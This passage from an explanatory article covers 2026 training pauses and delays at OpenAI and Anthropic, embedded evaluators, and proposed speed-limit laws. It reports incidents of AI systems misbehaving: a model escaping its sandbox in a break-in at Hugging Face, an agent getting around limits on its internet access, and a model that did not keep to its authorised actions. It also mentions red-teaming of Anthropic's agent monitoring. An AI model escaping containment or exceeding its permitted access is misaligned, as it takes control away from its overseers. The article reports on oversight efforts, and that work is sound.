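OpenAI acted mostly after something had gone wrong. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the August pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face, in which an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August, and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. In September another agent got around limits on its internet access, and OpenAI stopped much more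 than it had in August. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a test result stopping a planned launch of a finished model at a major laboratory. The September pause is harder to count as time for testing because it stopped evaluations as well as training. If a model can attack other companies during testing, the developer may have to secure the test environment before it can use any extra time.

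At a staff meeting in September, Altman had also raised the possibility of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). OpenAI was so short of computing power at the time that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. A slowdown may therefore have been less painful than usual, though there is no evidence that the shortage caused it.

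Anthropic, by contrast, says no incident caused its delay. It moved pre-training from November to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called the six-week delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

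Starting a training run later can improve the security and alignment methods that are ready when training begins, but it does not by itself give anyone more time with the finished model. If Anthropic starts six weeks late, trains the model at its usual speed and tests it for a week, evaluators still get only that week. The hold on general releases comes closer to what evaluators have asked for, because the models being held already exist. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the hold is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development.

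### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's September essay had proposed gaining time differently, by letting evaluators in before a model was finished. Under his plan, each frontier company would host a permanent outside team with access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents and examine how models were trained. He committed Anthropic to this without waiting for others, and Altman followed. Leading developers endorsed similar steps in a voluntary accord with the White House at the end of September.

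Charnock and colleagues describe two early trials. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which often made mistakes.

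Nuclear regulators, bank supervisors and meat inspectors already work on site. An AI evaluator based permanently at a developer doesn't need a gap between the end of training and the launch to test a model, and can see how staff use it internally before its public release. Charnock and colleagues want continuous assessment and a detailed public report at least every three months. The developer could redact sensitive details but not unwelcome conclusions, and the evaluators could take serious concerns to its board and eventually to a government. Companies worry about leaks of trade secrets and about legal trouble if evaluators find something improper.

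In November, after a longer stay at Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times and adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. If the central estimate is right, six weeks in late 2026 contain about as much progress as twelve weeks did a year earlier. Any fixed waiting period, including the EU's four weeks, therefore covers a bigger jump in ability than it used to.

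### A speed limit in law

The METR report gave Amodei some evidence for *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the proposal he published on 30 November. He rejects a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that help build their successors, and limits on capability that rise only as safety improves. Under the capability limits, the government could block the training or deployment of a model that passed a threshold without matching safeguards.

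The speed limit would be a waiting period of 60 to 90 days after a company trains a new frontier model. During that time the company could not use the model to make future models more capable, so that people could study it first. Anthropic is trying the idea with a 14-day wait of its own, which exempts safety work. That is half as long as the EU's 20 business days, while 60 to 90 days would be two or three times as long. The EU's period is for testers, whereas Anthropic could wait 14 days without giving outsiders any access, and could in principle sell the model in the meantime.

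The same day, OpenAI published a proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how far AI may surpass people. The first shared threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI said its September pause had set it back against competitors, and that common standards would let a company be careful without falling behind. It did not name anyone to enforce those standards.

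### Self-interest and rivals

Many critics think Anthropic's caution is self-serving. A year before the delays, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of using fear to achieve "regulatory capture". Albergotti (2025) disagreed in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judging that Amodei and Jack Clark were sincerely worried. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that racing for customers and investors makes AI more dangerous, but asks why the industry should police itself. Karpf also points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when it called for a slowdown.

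Tech Trenches makes the most detailed case. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. The company disclosed the delay to investors as a business risk on 26 October, then presented it as safety leadership eleven days after its shares began trading. It also released new models on 9 November. Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work during the 14 days, and its essay doesn't say that anyone checks.

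Some of the evidence supports Anthropic, though. The company probably did delay something, since, as the blog concedes, a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. The rise of about 16% in its share price on the day the essay came out is weak evidence that the delay cost it nothing, because index funds were due to buy the stock that day anyway. Embedded evaluators could settle the question of the dates if Anthropic let them publish what they saw. Amodei agrees with his critics about self-regulation. He wrote that nobody should trust it "as a complete solution", and he wants a law that would bind Anthropic too.

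A law could still favour the companies that are already ahead. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, says in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that incumbents could shut out newcomers if only firms with "armies of lawyers" could afford to comply with the rules. Amodei's proposal covers only developers at or near the frontier, which spares most start-ups, but a company trying to reach the frontier would face the same costs with less money. Le Pogam also objects that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who could block a model.

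Others argue that delays help rivals. Freedom Bunker notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and doubts that China would slow down at all. Anthropic's six-week delay bound only Anthropic, much as its decision to hold back Claude in 2022 had. Amodei proposes binding all American developers at once and continuing to restrict chip exports to China, whose models he estimates are up to a year behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that this lead leaves room for reasonable precautions. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination among the companies would be legally difficult without government support.

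Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate", so a race to match them isn't worth having if it also speeds up the race to build more powerful AI. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei's speed limit had no bill or sponsor when he proposed it. In October, Politico had reported on a draft that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. The draft would have let the government ask a judge to halt a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than a billion dollars in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.
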